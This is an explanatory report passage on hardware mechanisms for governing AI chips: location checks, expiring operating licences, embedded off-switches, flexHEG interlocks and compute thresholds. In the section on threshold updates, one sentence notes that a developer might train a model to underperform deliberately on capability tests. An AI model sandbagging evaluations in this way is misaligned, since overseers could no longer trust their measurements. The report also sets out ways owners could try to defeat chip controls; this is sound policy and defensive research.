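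In a location check, the server around the chip only passes messages along, so it needs even less trust than in weight protection, where it handles unencrypted weights. A hostile server can delay or drop the messages, but it can't produce the signature. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told Mulligan that the check would not reveal the chip's exact location or anything about what the customer was doing with it.

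Chips that already have a device key could gain the ability to prove their location through new firmware. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told Mulligan that he didn't think this would be much work for Nvidia, and Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a full rollout could take as little as six months. But the owner has to install the update, and someone who has already smuggled a chip into China has no reason to.

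## How an operating licence can switch a chip off

A location check can reveal that a chip has gone missing, but the chip still works for whoever has it. An operating licence would make a missing chip useless once a signing authority, such as a regulator, stopped renewing the licence.

### A request, a signature and an allowance

Renewal takes four steps:

1. The chip generates a nonce and passes it to the owner's server.
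2. The owner sends the nonce to the authority, along with any information the authority requires, such as who is using the chip and where.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence containing the nonce and an allowance, which is a fixed amount of time or computation.
4. The owner loads the licence onto the chip. The chip checks the signature and the nonce, then adds the allowance to its balance.

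The remaining allowance falls as the chip works, and at zero the chip stops or slows down. An owner can't increase the allowance without invalidating the licence's signature. Each licence matches only one nonce, so the owner can't use it twice or on another chip. The chip has to check that the licence is fresh, which reverses the roles in a location check.

The scheme doesn't depend on how quickly messages travel, so the chip can stay off the internet. This is why it is called offline licensing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licences delivered on physical media and renewed manually. In a data centre with no outside network connection, an employee could carry the nonces out on a memory stick and bring the licences back. The authority doesn't have to trust the employee, because the chip would reject an altered licence.

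### Why permission should expire

A chip with an expiring licence stops working unless the licence is renewed, so a smuggler who disconnects it from the internet only prevents renewal. Letting chips run freely and sending an "off" signal to any that go missing would be less reliable. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that no such signal can reliably reach a chip in an unknown place if its holder has shielded it and disconnected it from the internet.

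The circuit for an off signal is easy enough to build. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) adds such a circuit to two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, in the code from which engineers produce a chip's layout. The circuit authenticates a 64-byte message using a secret key stored on the chip, then disables or slows computation. It takes up less than a millionth of the chip's area and checks a message in about 1,376 clock cycles, roughly a microsecond on a chip like the H100. Delivering the message is harder. Forzani tried hiding it in ordinary-looking sentences given to a language model, but found that statistical analysis could identify those sentences, which would let the chip's owner block them.

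An expiring licence stops a stolen chip more slowly than an off signal that gets through, because the chip keeps running until it has used its remaining allowance. If a licence fails to arrive, an honest owner's chip stops, whereas a failed off signal leaves a smuggler's chip running.

The authority also has to know when to refuse a licence. The shell company in CNAS's Malaysian case could have kept applying for licences after shipping its chips to China, and the chips would have kept working. But a smuggler would have to keep lying to the authority to get those licences, and inspections or location checks may expose the lies.

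### The firmware design of 2024

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier version that chip companies could deliver as a firmware update. This version replaces the nonce with a device ID, which identifies the chip, and a licence ID, which rises with each new licence. The licence also contains an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

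After secure boot, the chip looks for a stored licence that has the right device ID, a valid signature and a licence ID higher than any it has already used. It records the new ID and starts work. When the licence's allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for the next licence.

Numbered licences let the authority issue several in advance. If the power fails, the chip loses what remains of its current allowance but can start again on a stored licence. But an owner could stockpile licences and keep using the chip long after the authority stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, the authority demand an attestation report showing that the chip has used its earlier ones.

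The design needs three hardware features:

- **Firmware verification** prevents the owner from installing firmware without the licence check.
- **Rollback protection** prevents a return to the manufacturer's older firmware, which has a valid signature but no licence check.
- **Secure non-volatile memory** holds the device ID and the record of used licences. With ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the contents before using a licence, restore them afterwards and use the licence again.

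Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three, but they don't specify how much secure memory is free. The fuses that store the minimum firmware version may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. At one bit per licence, monthly licences would need 60 bits over five years, and daily licences more than 1,800. A chip without enough secure memory could instead request permission with a nonce each time it starts.

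Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months to develop and a more robust version six, and that deployment would be possible within a year. The work would probably be simpler than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the firmware wouldn't need to distinguish between kinds of workload. In April 2026, Ansari still rated licensing built on existing security hardware as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research.

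As with location checks, owners of chips already sold would have to install the update. Petrie proposes requiring this by law, or making the update a condition of their warranty or of easy approval for future purchases.

The design's stated weakness is physical attack. Because the design adds no new hardware, an attacker might tamper with the wires that carry the usage count, or disable whatever halts the chip. The firmware could compare several clocks and cancel the remaining allowance if they disagree. Petrie thinks that physical attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, but nobody has tested this on a licensed AI chip. A software flaw could be worse, since the owner could exploit it on every chip at almost no extra cost. A fix in a later release wouldn't stop an owner who had already bypassed the licence check and had no reason to update.

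### Thousands of checks on one chip

In 2025, Petrie proposed an embedded off-switch in response to this weakness. It would replace the single licence check with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block generates its own nonces, checks its own licences and keeps its own balance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

Each block also performs a small task that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right according to the first bit of an address. The block subtracts one from its balance for each operation and stops at zero. A few stopped blocks are enough to make the chip's results wrong. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them.

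The largest part of a block is the circuit that checks signatures. Researchers have built a compact one for ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, counting four per gate and including the other parts. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

The blocks store only the authority's public key, so they contain no secret for an attacker to extract. Physically editing them would be slow, because the features of a modern AI chip are smaller than most common circuit-editing tools can resolve, and each chip would need thousands of edits. An attacker might instead use a laser or a change in voltage to cause brief faults and try to make a block skip its check. Such faults are unreliable even against one circuit, and the blocks could run their checks at random times so that a single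 pulse wouldn't affect them all.

Having many blocks doesn't protect against a weakness they all share. Anyone who steals the signing key, or finds a way to forge signatures, can issue licences for every block. An owner might also run useful work through parts of the chip that no block controls, so auditors would have to check the layout. Ansari notes that the blocks are also exposed across the chip, with no tamper-proof boundary around them.

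To avoid relying on one signature scheme, Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block, including one that uses no cryptography. This kind shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and each monthly licence must reveal 50 of them, which the block picks at random. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. An attacker who had recorded them all would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in the next request and have to guess the rest. Trying all 2²⁵ possibilities at one per second would take about a year for a single block.

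Petrie reports no prototype of the complete design, though its main parts exist separately. Forzani's circuit suggests that a switch can be very small, but it used a single module and an off signal. Building thousands of blocks into a commercial chip would complicate its layout, and a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequately hardened hardware, and Ansari cites a further four years for the new chips to become widespread.

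### Counting time or counting work

A licence can expire on a date or after a certain amount of work. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and its owner keeps it 40 per cent busy. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, it performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²¹ operations.

An authority could therefore issue a licence for either 30 days or 10²¹ operations and this owner would notice little difference, though other owners would. The table also includes clock cycles, assuming a steady 1.7 billion per second.

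| Licence counts | Allowance | Duration if the chip is 80 per cent busy | Unused licences while the chip is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | 30 days | 30 days | Expire on schedule |
| Clock cycles | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 30 days | Stay valid |
| Operations | 10²¹ | 15 days | Stay valid |

Basing a licence's expiry on real time is the strictest option against theft, because the licence expires even if the thief leaves the chip in a warehouse. It also prevents stockpiling. But it requires a clock that keeps running without outside power and that the owner can't slow down. O'Gara and colleagues note that an attacker might try to slow the clock by changing its temperature or interfering with its power supply, and they say a secure clock needs further research.

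An operation-based licence doesn't require the chip to know the date, and it limits how much a thief can use a stolen chip. If each of the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case had held one full licence, together they could have performed about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in China before stopping. That is about a fortieth of the 10²⁶ operations above which a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. But the chip must count its operations reliably. AI chips already have performance counters that can do this, which engineers use to find faults, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset them.

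Petrie chose clock cycles for the firmware design because every AI chip can count them and their number closely tracks running time. An owner who slows the clock to make a licence last longer gains nothing, because the computation slows too. For a licence that only has to turn a chip on or off, counting cycles is probably the best choice until chips have secure clocks, provided the authority limits how many licences an owner can store.

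### When the issuer fails

Signing licences takes little computing power. If a million chips each need one licence every 30 days, the authority signs an average of about 0.4 licences per second. An ordinary computer can sign thousands per second.

Embedded off-switches need far more licences. Petrie considers 1,000 blocks per chip, each receiving two licences a day. A million chips would then need two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 per second. Several servers could issue these, but every block restarts with a balance of zero after a power failure. A data centre with 100,000 chips would need 100 million new licences before it could resume full operation, which would take more than an hour at 23,000 per second even if the authority served nobody else.

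The nonces also have to leave the building. Petrie estimates that they take up about 10 kilobytes per chip, or one gigabyte for that data centre. Random numbers look like encrypted data, so a guard at a secure site couldn't easily tell whether a file of nonces also contained stolen secrets.

An outage at the authority would be a much more serious problem than the cost of signing. Suppose a million chips have 30-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, and each renews only when its licence runs out. About 33,000 chips would stop on each day of the outage, and after 30 days they would all have stopped. If every chip renewed with ten days left, none would stop for the first ten days. Chips that a company installed and licensed together would stop together. Longer licences give the authority more time to recover, but they also give a thief more time to use a stolen chip. Petrie suggests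 licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

Losing the private signing key would be worse than an outage, because the authority could not issue another licence unless the chips' matching public key was replaced. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could replace it with an update. In the embedded design, the public key is wired into the chip and cannot be changed, so destroying every copy of the private key would permanently disable the chips, and a thief who copied it could issue licences for as long as the chips lasted. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. Sharing the power to sign among several parties would also make theft harder.

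NVIDIA objects in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that kill switches create single points of failure. That is a fair description of a licensing system with one issuer and one key. Backups and early renewal can make a failure less likely, but the chips would still depend on an outside party in a way that today's chips don't. The Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch, according to wording quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group.

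### Licences for chip features

Companies have already sold licences that unlock parts of a chip. Intel On Demand let customers activate accelerators (circuits for particular tasks) already built into their Xeon server processors. Customers could pay once for permanent use or pay by usage. Ansari reports that RAND compared this product to its own version of offline licensing, in which a GPU without a valid licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

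Intel appears to have abandoned the scheme. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, the company archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documentation from its website. Critics had objected that customers were paying again for circuits they had already bought. The product shows that a company can build usage-based licences into a server chip, but it is weak evidence that a licence controlling the whole chip would work. Intel customers without a licence lost an optional feature but could keep using the processor, so they had less reason to attack the mechanism, and its failure would have done less harm.

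### What the licence needs from the module

The module already checks firmware signatures, and it can check licence signatures the same way. It also needs the authority's public key, stored where the owner can't replace it, and a way to recognise used licences, using either a random number generator for nonces or a device ID with a counter that never goes down.

Unlike a location check, an operating licence requires the module to have a usage meter that the owner can't reset and to control something essential to the chip's work. O'Gara and colleagues describe limiting a single function, such as memory transfers, instead of stopping the whole chip. At RAND's figure of 1 per cent of normal performance, an owner could still start the chip and load a new licence, but 2,400 smuggled chips would do the work of 24.

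The basic licence check doesn't depend on a secret device key, because the module checks the authority's signature and signs nothing itself. Someone who extracted the key from a chip could fake the chip's location but couldn't create a licence. The key does matter if the authority wants signed proof, before it renews a licence, that the chip has used its earlier licences or installed the latest firmware. CNAS sees the firmware condition as a benefit, since owners who need new licences would have to keep installing security updates.

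## Limiting what a chip may compute

An operating licence controls whether a chip runs but doesn't restrict what it computes. A licensed chip could answer a chatbot's users, forecast the weather or help to train a model more capable than any before it. A workload limit would allow the first two uses but stop a training run that exceeded a set size.

The fullest design for such limits is flexHEG. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the original aim as a chip that would enforce internationally agreed rules by itself. It would have no software bugs, resist all tampering and report nothing to anyone, so no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was.

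Petrie, Dalrymple and colleagues concluded that early versions couldn't achieve this. A chip can't observe its user's intentions, and nobody should assume a new design is flawless before it has been widely used. Inspectors would probably have to visit the chips, so someone would have to keep a list of owners and locations. The revised proposal keeps the open design and the updatable rules but makes enforcement optional. An owner could use flexHEG only to prove facts about past work, such as how many operations went into a model, or the hardware could block work that breaks a rule.

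### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

The security module in today's chips checks which firmware starts but doesn't monitor the calculations that come afterwards. In flexHEG, a guarantee processor observes the AI chip's data and instructions, compares them with the current rules and signs statements about the result. The processor needs a reliable clock, a random number generator and protected storage for its keys.

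Keeping this processor separate from the AI chip makes it easier to audit, because it can be small and simple, and its designers can publish the whole design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so it can recompute samples of the chip's results. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, in case one contains a backdoor.

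A secure enclosure stops the owner from disconnecting the guarantee processor. If flexHEG only reports, a tamper-evident enclosure may be enough, because an inspector can find the damage and disregard the chip's reports. To enforce rules, flexHEG needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which disables the AI chip before an attacker can remove its restrictions. Such an enclosure might have a fine conducting mesh in its walls, whose electrical resistance changes when someone drills through it, and a battery that keeps the sensors working when the power is off. The enclosure could disable the chip by discharging a large capacitor into the circuits or by triggering thousands of tiny one-way switches built into the chip.

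Heat and repairs make the enclosure harder to build. A Blackwell B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the protective boundary without giving an attacker a way in. A box around a whole rack would be quicker to design than one around each chip, but chips fail, and opening the box for repairs weakens the protection. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that a sealed box can keep working after a few failures. They think nation states could probably break even the best enclosures available today, at an unknown cost per device.

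### The interlock

Petrie and Aarne prefer a layout called the interlock, which puts the guarantee processor on the only path into and out of the AI chip. Data and instructions wait in a buffer, where the guarantee processor can read, record or encrypt them, or hold them back. A guarantee processor plugged in beside the chip could read the chip's memory, but an attacker might feed it false readings while the chip did something else. Because the interlock controls everything that enters or leaves the chip, its designers need to know less about the chip's internal design, which would make it easier to adapt to chips from several companies.

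One way to build an interlock is to replace the network interface controller, the component that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Current controllers handle up to 800 gigabits per second and already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits. Amazon uses its own version, Nitro, as a security boundary between cloud customers, and is installing its own network cards in Nvidia's NVL72 racks. An outside company could therefore develop such an interlock without waiting for Nvidia to redesign its GPUs. But the large cloud companies have their own network hardware and protocols, which would be costly to replace.

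The network controller doesn't carry the NVLink traffic between GPUs in the same rack, so an interlock at the controller would have to treat all the GPUs behind it as one unit, inside one enclosure. It would also have to cover the separate connection that servers use to reach the internet and stored files, or data could leave unobserved.

Placing the interlock closer to the chip gives it a better view but a faster stream to handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 simple operations per byte. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second and exchange 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, so encrypting all of that traffic would take

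900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3 per cent

of its computing power. The share is about 0.5 per cent for the slower connection that leads to the wider network and 11 per cent for the chip's traffic with its own memory. Dedicated encryption circuits might reduce these figures.

### Counting operations across many chips

The number of operations used to train a model is a rough guide to its capabilities, and European and American rules have set thresholds based on it. A counter on each chip isn't enough to enforce such a threshold. If 10,000 chips share a training run of 10²⁶ operations, each performs only 10²², the same number it would perform in ten months of answering chatbot users. A developer could also falsely claim that 80 per cent of a data centre was serving customers when all of it was training one model.

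Petrie and Aarne's solution is to attach a history to the data. Each interlock keeps a log of every chip whose work could have influenced the data it now holds, with a count for each:

1. The operator switches each chip off long enough to clear its memory, then on again.
2. The chip's interlock creates a new session number and sets its own count to zero.
3. As the chip works, the interlock adds the chip's operations to that count.
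4. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock sends its whole log first.
5. The receiving interlock adds any chips that are new to its own log. For a chip already listed, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

If Lᵢ(s) is the count that interlock i holds for chip s, then on receiving data from interlock j it sets

Lᵢ(s) = max(Lᵢ(s), Lⱼ(s))

for every chip s. The total behind its data is the sum of all the entries.

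Keeping separate entries prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With the log, A's interlock counts its own 2,000 only once and gets the correct total, 3,000.

Each entry takes about 30 bytes, so a log covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes and take 0.3 milliseconds to send at 100 gigabytes per second. Petrie and Aarne consider the log small compared with the gigabytes that chips normally exchange, and suggest that intermediate devices could combine the counts of whole groups if sending it became a burden.

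A chip might also perform more work after its log has gone out but before all the data has followed. The interlock therefore adds an allowance to the count it sends, and stops the outgoing data if the chip exceeds that allowance. Encryption and authentication between interlocks prevent an outsider from altering a log in transit, but an attacker who has taken over an interlock could still send results with a false history.

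An interlock halts the work when its total reaches the limit, for example 10²⁶ operations. A milder rule could require a licence or particular safety measures above that number. If flexHEG is used only for reporting, the interlock signs a certificate to accompany the finished model. The certificate can state that the total was below 10²⁶ without revealing the exact figure.

A developer could try to evade the limit by saving a half-trained model, restarting the chips with their counts at zero and loading the model as if it were new training data. The interlocks therefore have to restrict incoming data. An auditor could inspect the data and sign its hash, or the interlocks could accept a large file only if its hash had been on record for three months. Under the second rule, a developer would have to wait three months to continue a halted run, and reaching 10²⁷ operations in steps of 10²⁶ would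 take at least 30 months by Petrie and Aarne's estimate. Small amounts of data, such as users' questions, could enter without delay, but the interlocks would record how much had entered so that nobody could bring in a model piece by piece.

All of this depends on an accurate local count in step 3, which Petrie and Aarne assume the interlock can keep. The interlock could read the AI chip's performance counters, examine the programs sent to the chip, or estimate the count from the chip's power use. Performance counters are the most direct method, but users can currently reset them, and relying on them still means trusting the AI chip.

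### Limiting how many chips work together

A rule limiting how many chips may exchange data at high speed would not require counting operations. Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips need to communicate. Each guarantee processor requests permission from an outside authority to send data to the chips on its list, and receives a signed approval containing their public keys. It then creates a random session key to encrypt its outgoing data, encrypts that key with each approved chip's public key, and sends each chip its encrypted copy. Chips not on the list can't decrypt the data.

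The authority can refuse to approve a group above a certain size. It has to consider the whole connected group, because chips with 1,000 permitted partners each could otherwise form a chain of any length.

The table shows why group size matters. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, as in the licence example, so 10,000 chips reach 10²⁶ operations in 10²⁶ / (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.

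| Chips in the group | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 290 days |
| 72 (one rack) | 110 years | 11 years |

Limiting groups to 1,000 chips would make a training run of 10²⁶ operations impractical, since the chips would be obsolete before it finished. The limit would hardly affect a company that serves a model from separate racks. Petrie and colleagues list a maximum group size among the simple rules a chip could fall back on if its licence or full set of rules expired.

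A developer might try to join several permitted groups through slower connections or a hidden device that passes data between them. Petrie and Aarne think delaying outside data by even a few seconds could slow such a combined run considerably. The limit would have to fall as chips got faster, because 1,000 chips of a later generation could do the work of several thousand H100s.

### Telling one workload from another

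Operation counts and group limits can be enforced without identifying what the chips are doing. Enforcing a rule that restricts training but not the use of finished models requires identifying the type of computation, as does enforcing a rule against a particular method, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. On a single chip, training by any method and using a finished model may all look like ordinary matrix multiplication.

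Software on the guarantee processor could guess the type of work from power use, memory use and traffic between chips. But a developer could keep altering a forbidden workload until the software accepted it, and an honest developer might have to reveal secret work to clear a false alarm. Keeping the classification method secret would make cheating harder, but it would also prevent owners and governments from checking what the guarantee processor does, and the ability to check this is one of flexHEG's main selling points.

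Petrie and Aarne consider declarations more promising. The developer's software would describe each operation as the chip performed it, and the guarantee processor would recompute a random sample to catch false descriptions. Together, the descriptions would form a graph of how each result was computed. At roughly 10 kilobytes per second per chip, 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte of records every second, too much for each processor to keep a copy. Someone would still have to write programs that recognise activities such as reinforcement learning in the graph. Petrie and Aarne estimate that basic checks, such as counting operations or connected chips, would take four person-years of work, and that exploring the harder ones would take more than ten.

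Some differences between uses don't appear in the computation. For example, a chip runs the same computation to search for weaknesses in a computer system whether the user means to repair them or exploit them.

Company records, which need no special hardware, raise a similar problem. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log the model, data and GPU time behind each workload and classify it as, for example, research or customer use. They argue that their basic method could not verify a slowdown in AI development if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. For a company with 100,000 chips, that is 6,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about 16 months.

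### When the threshold goes out of date

Even a perfect count of operations is of little use if developers can train dangerous models with fewer than the limit allows. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Chips that halted at 10²⁶ operations would not have stopped those training runs.

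backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying computation. A reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. That is a fair correction, and a limit of 10²⁶ might still have caught the very strongest models. It would not have caught the ones just behind them.

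Reaching a given capability takes fewer operations as developers find better algorithms and data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the number fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with an older estimate of about threefold a year based on models up to 2023. The new estimate includes improvements made after initial training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the number falls severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more.

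Even the slowest of these rates would quickly undermine a fixed limit. With a threefold improvement each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a group of 1,000 chips could train it in less than 11 months instead of eight years. With a sixteenfold improvement each year, the same group could train it in six months after one year of progress.

Anthropic has responded by recommending a lower regulatory threshold. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had proposed 10²⁵ operations since June and that this might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of progress at a rate of threefold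 a year, but only ten months at sixteenfold a year.

Petrie and colleagues propose updating rules as they become outdated. The parties authorised to approve changes could lower the limit on chips already in use, and a guarantee processor could block its chip if the owner hadn't installed an update for three months. Even if the number of operations needed for training fell sixteenfold a year, it would only halve in three months, so the hardware could keep up if the authorities knew where to set the limit. But a new limit can't undo a model that someone has already trained.

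Updates also can't reach chips without flexHEG. Petrie and colleagues accept that determined groups will always have some of these chips, and that flexHEG could govern only the most computation-intensive AI development. As training requires less computation, a smaller hidden cluster is enough to reach any given capability. This is a more serious objection than an outdated limit, because lowering the limit for monitored chips doesn't restrict hidden clusters.

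An update could replace the operation count with a test of the model itself. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that would test a model regularly during training and stop the training if the model became too capable. But a developer might train a model to do badly on the tests, and preventing that remains an open problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan points out that this measure doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss alone would therefore not restrict improvements made in that stage.

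### Prototypes

The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mentioned in April 2025 measures a chip's power use at high resolution from outside the chip. An owner would find it hard to falsify the readings without altering the hardware, so the readings could reveal that a chip was running a much heavier workload than its owner claimed. But they give only a rough idea of the number of operations and don't show where the results go. Petrie and Aarne describe the interlock and the count across many chips as designs, not working systems.

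The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were then developing software that records how a developer trained a model. EQTY Lab's version uses keys in the server's processor and GPU to sign a list of the programs and data loaded for training. An auditor can check that list, but the developer can still train another model without the software.

Forzani's 2026 off-switch circuit doesn't measure a chip's work, and Ansari still classed on-chip counting as a research problem that April.

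## Which components the four jobs can share, and what sharing saves

A module that did all four jobs would need the parts required by the most demanding job, the workload limit. The savings from sharing depend on how many of those parts the other jobs can use, and on how many of them chip companies have already built.

### What each job needs

In the table, "needed" means that a job's main published designs depend on the component, and "helpful" means that the component would make the job more secure or more reliable.

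| Component | Weight protection | Location verification | Operating licence | Workload limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature-checked firmware | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Rollback protection | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Device key and attestation | Needed | Needed | Helpful | Needed |
| Encrypted data links | Needed | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Needed |
| Trusted clock or counter | Unnecessary | Helpful | Needed | Needed |
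| View of the workload | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Needed |
| Power to stop the chip | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Needed | Needed |
| Secure enclosure | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Needed |

All four jobs depend on checked firmware and rollback protection, because an owner who could install altered firmware, or an old version with a known flaw, could defeat any of the jobs. All four can also use the device key and attestation, though an operating licence can work without them. A signed report helps the authority decide whether to renew the licence.

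Location verification needs no further components. IAPS lists three requirements for the chip: a unique secret key, a narrow interface for answering challenges, and software to contact the landmarks. A chip that had to shut itself down after too long without passing a check might also need a clock, and it would need a way to stop its own work.

Only operating licences and workload limits need the power to stop the chip, and workload limits don't need it if they only report. A tamper-resistant meter has wider uses, and CNAS expects one to make both licences and location checks more robust.

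Chip companies have already built most of the components the four jobs share, so sharing them saves little new work. A shared effort could save the most on physical protection, the largest unfinished component that would help all four.

### The CNAS module

In 2024, CNAS sketched a hardened module for every high-end data-centre AI chip. The module would block a chip if its firmware, or any licence it required, was out of date. The approved firmware would handle other jobs, such as limiting how the owner uses the chip or signing reports about its work, so a government could add a new job through an update after the chips were sold. A chip for a trusted buyer could contain the module without ever needing a licence. CNAS suggests that governments could leave the features unused until a threat appeared.

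How much hardening the module needs depends on its owner. CNAS considers three settings: minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to escape detection, so a tamper-evident chip and occasional inspections may be enough. An open adversary doesn't mind being caught, so the chip has to resist the attack. CNAS would start with firmware licences on risky exports, then add tamper evidence, and work towards tamper-proofing in later generations. The module would also need outside support, including records of who owns each chip.

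The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that the same hardware, flexHEG's guarantee processor and enclosure, could protect weights, verify location and enforce computation limits. It could also confirm that a model had passed a safety test or detect sabotage of a training run. IFP proposes a three-year public research programme, costing about $30 million, to build a prototype and test it in realistic conditions. Industry would then finish the product.

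Petrie and Aarne point out that one small processor inside many Intel CPUs, the Management Engine, already supports both anti-theft features and the licensing of chip functions. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores, some of which can reach everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. A shared module could therefore begin as new firmware on existing cores. But outsiders would find it harder to check firmware on a proprietary chip than to check a simple processor with a published design, and Intel's engine is closed and deliberately obscured.

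Ansari doubts that one design suits every use. He suggests adapting existing performance counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and reserving enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. The counters cost least because they are already on the chip, but they are also the easiest to tamper with. If a domestic regulator required the enclosed processors, it would pay for protection against attackers it might never face.

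### Caliptra, a root of trust that competitors share

Chip companies already share one foundation for this kind of module: Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that a designer can build into a larger chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia established the project in 2022. Microsoft's announcement, *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*, describes a reusable block for CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators that produces cryptographic proof of the hardware protections around confidential workloads.

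The CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open chip designs, now runs the project. According to its presentation *Caliptra* (2025), the group publishes the specification, circuit code and firmware, and anyone may contribute to them or build them into a chip. Major technical decisions need votes from at least three of the four founding companies.

Large customers gave chip makers a reason to take part in Caliptra. Drawing on conversations with engineers at the 2022 launch, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reported that Microsoft and Google would require a Caliptra-based root of trust in every processor, network chip and storage controller supplied to their data centres. The two companies had apparently wanted different kinds of root of trust. A common design could save a supplier selling to both from building and testing two versions.

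By late 2026 the project had spread well beyond its founders. Microsoft reports broad adoption since version 1.0, and CHIPS Alliance (2025) released the circuit code for version 2.1 in October 2025. A year later, according to CHIPS Alliance, speakers from Intel, Marvell and the four founding companies took part in conference sessions on Caliptra and a related project, with topics including device identity, key distribution and attestation. Taking part in these sessions doesn't prove that a company's AI chips contain Caliptra. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips start from the company's own Foundation Security Processor.

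Ansari notes that a guarantee processor could also be based on Caliptra or on OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust. Designers would still have to add the means of observing the workload, the usage meter and the enclosure. Caliptra is some evidence that competitors will share a security component when their largest customers ask for it, but weaker evidence that they would share one that restricts those customers.

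### One development and certification effort

Petrie and Aarne estimated the labour needed to develop flexHEG, and their estimate gives a rough measure of how much of that work the other jobs could use.

| Work | Person-years | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 | All four jobs |
| Guarantee processor, including a survey of existing hardware | 12–44 | All four jobs, at least in part |
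| System for recording and checking what chips compute | About 24 | Workload limits |
| Programs that test the records against rules | 14 or more | Workload limits |

The enclosure and processor together would take 14 to 54 person-years, about a quarter to three-fifths of the total. The remaining 38 or more person-years would benefit only workload limits. Location verification would gain least from the shared work because it needs little of the processor. These figures exclude the work of fitting the parts into commercial chips, which Petrie and Aarne consider the main uncertainty.

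A full development programme outside the chip companies would cost an estimated $10 million to $100 million. Even the higher figure is only $100 per chip if spread over a million chips, so avoiding duplicate work would save only a modest amount of money. The time saved may matter more, because few organisations have all the skills required. IFP argues that no ordinary company in the industry has the necessary combination of skills, resources and incentives.

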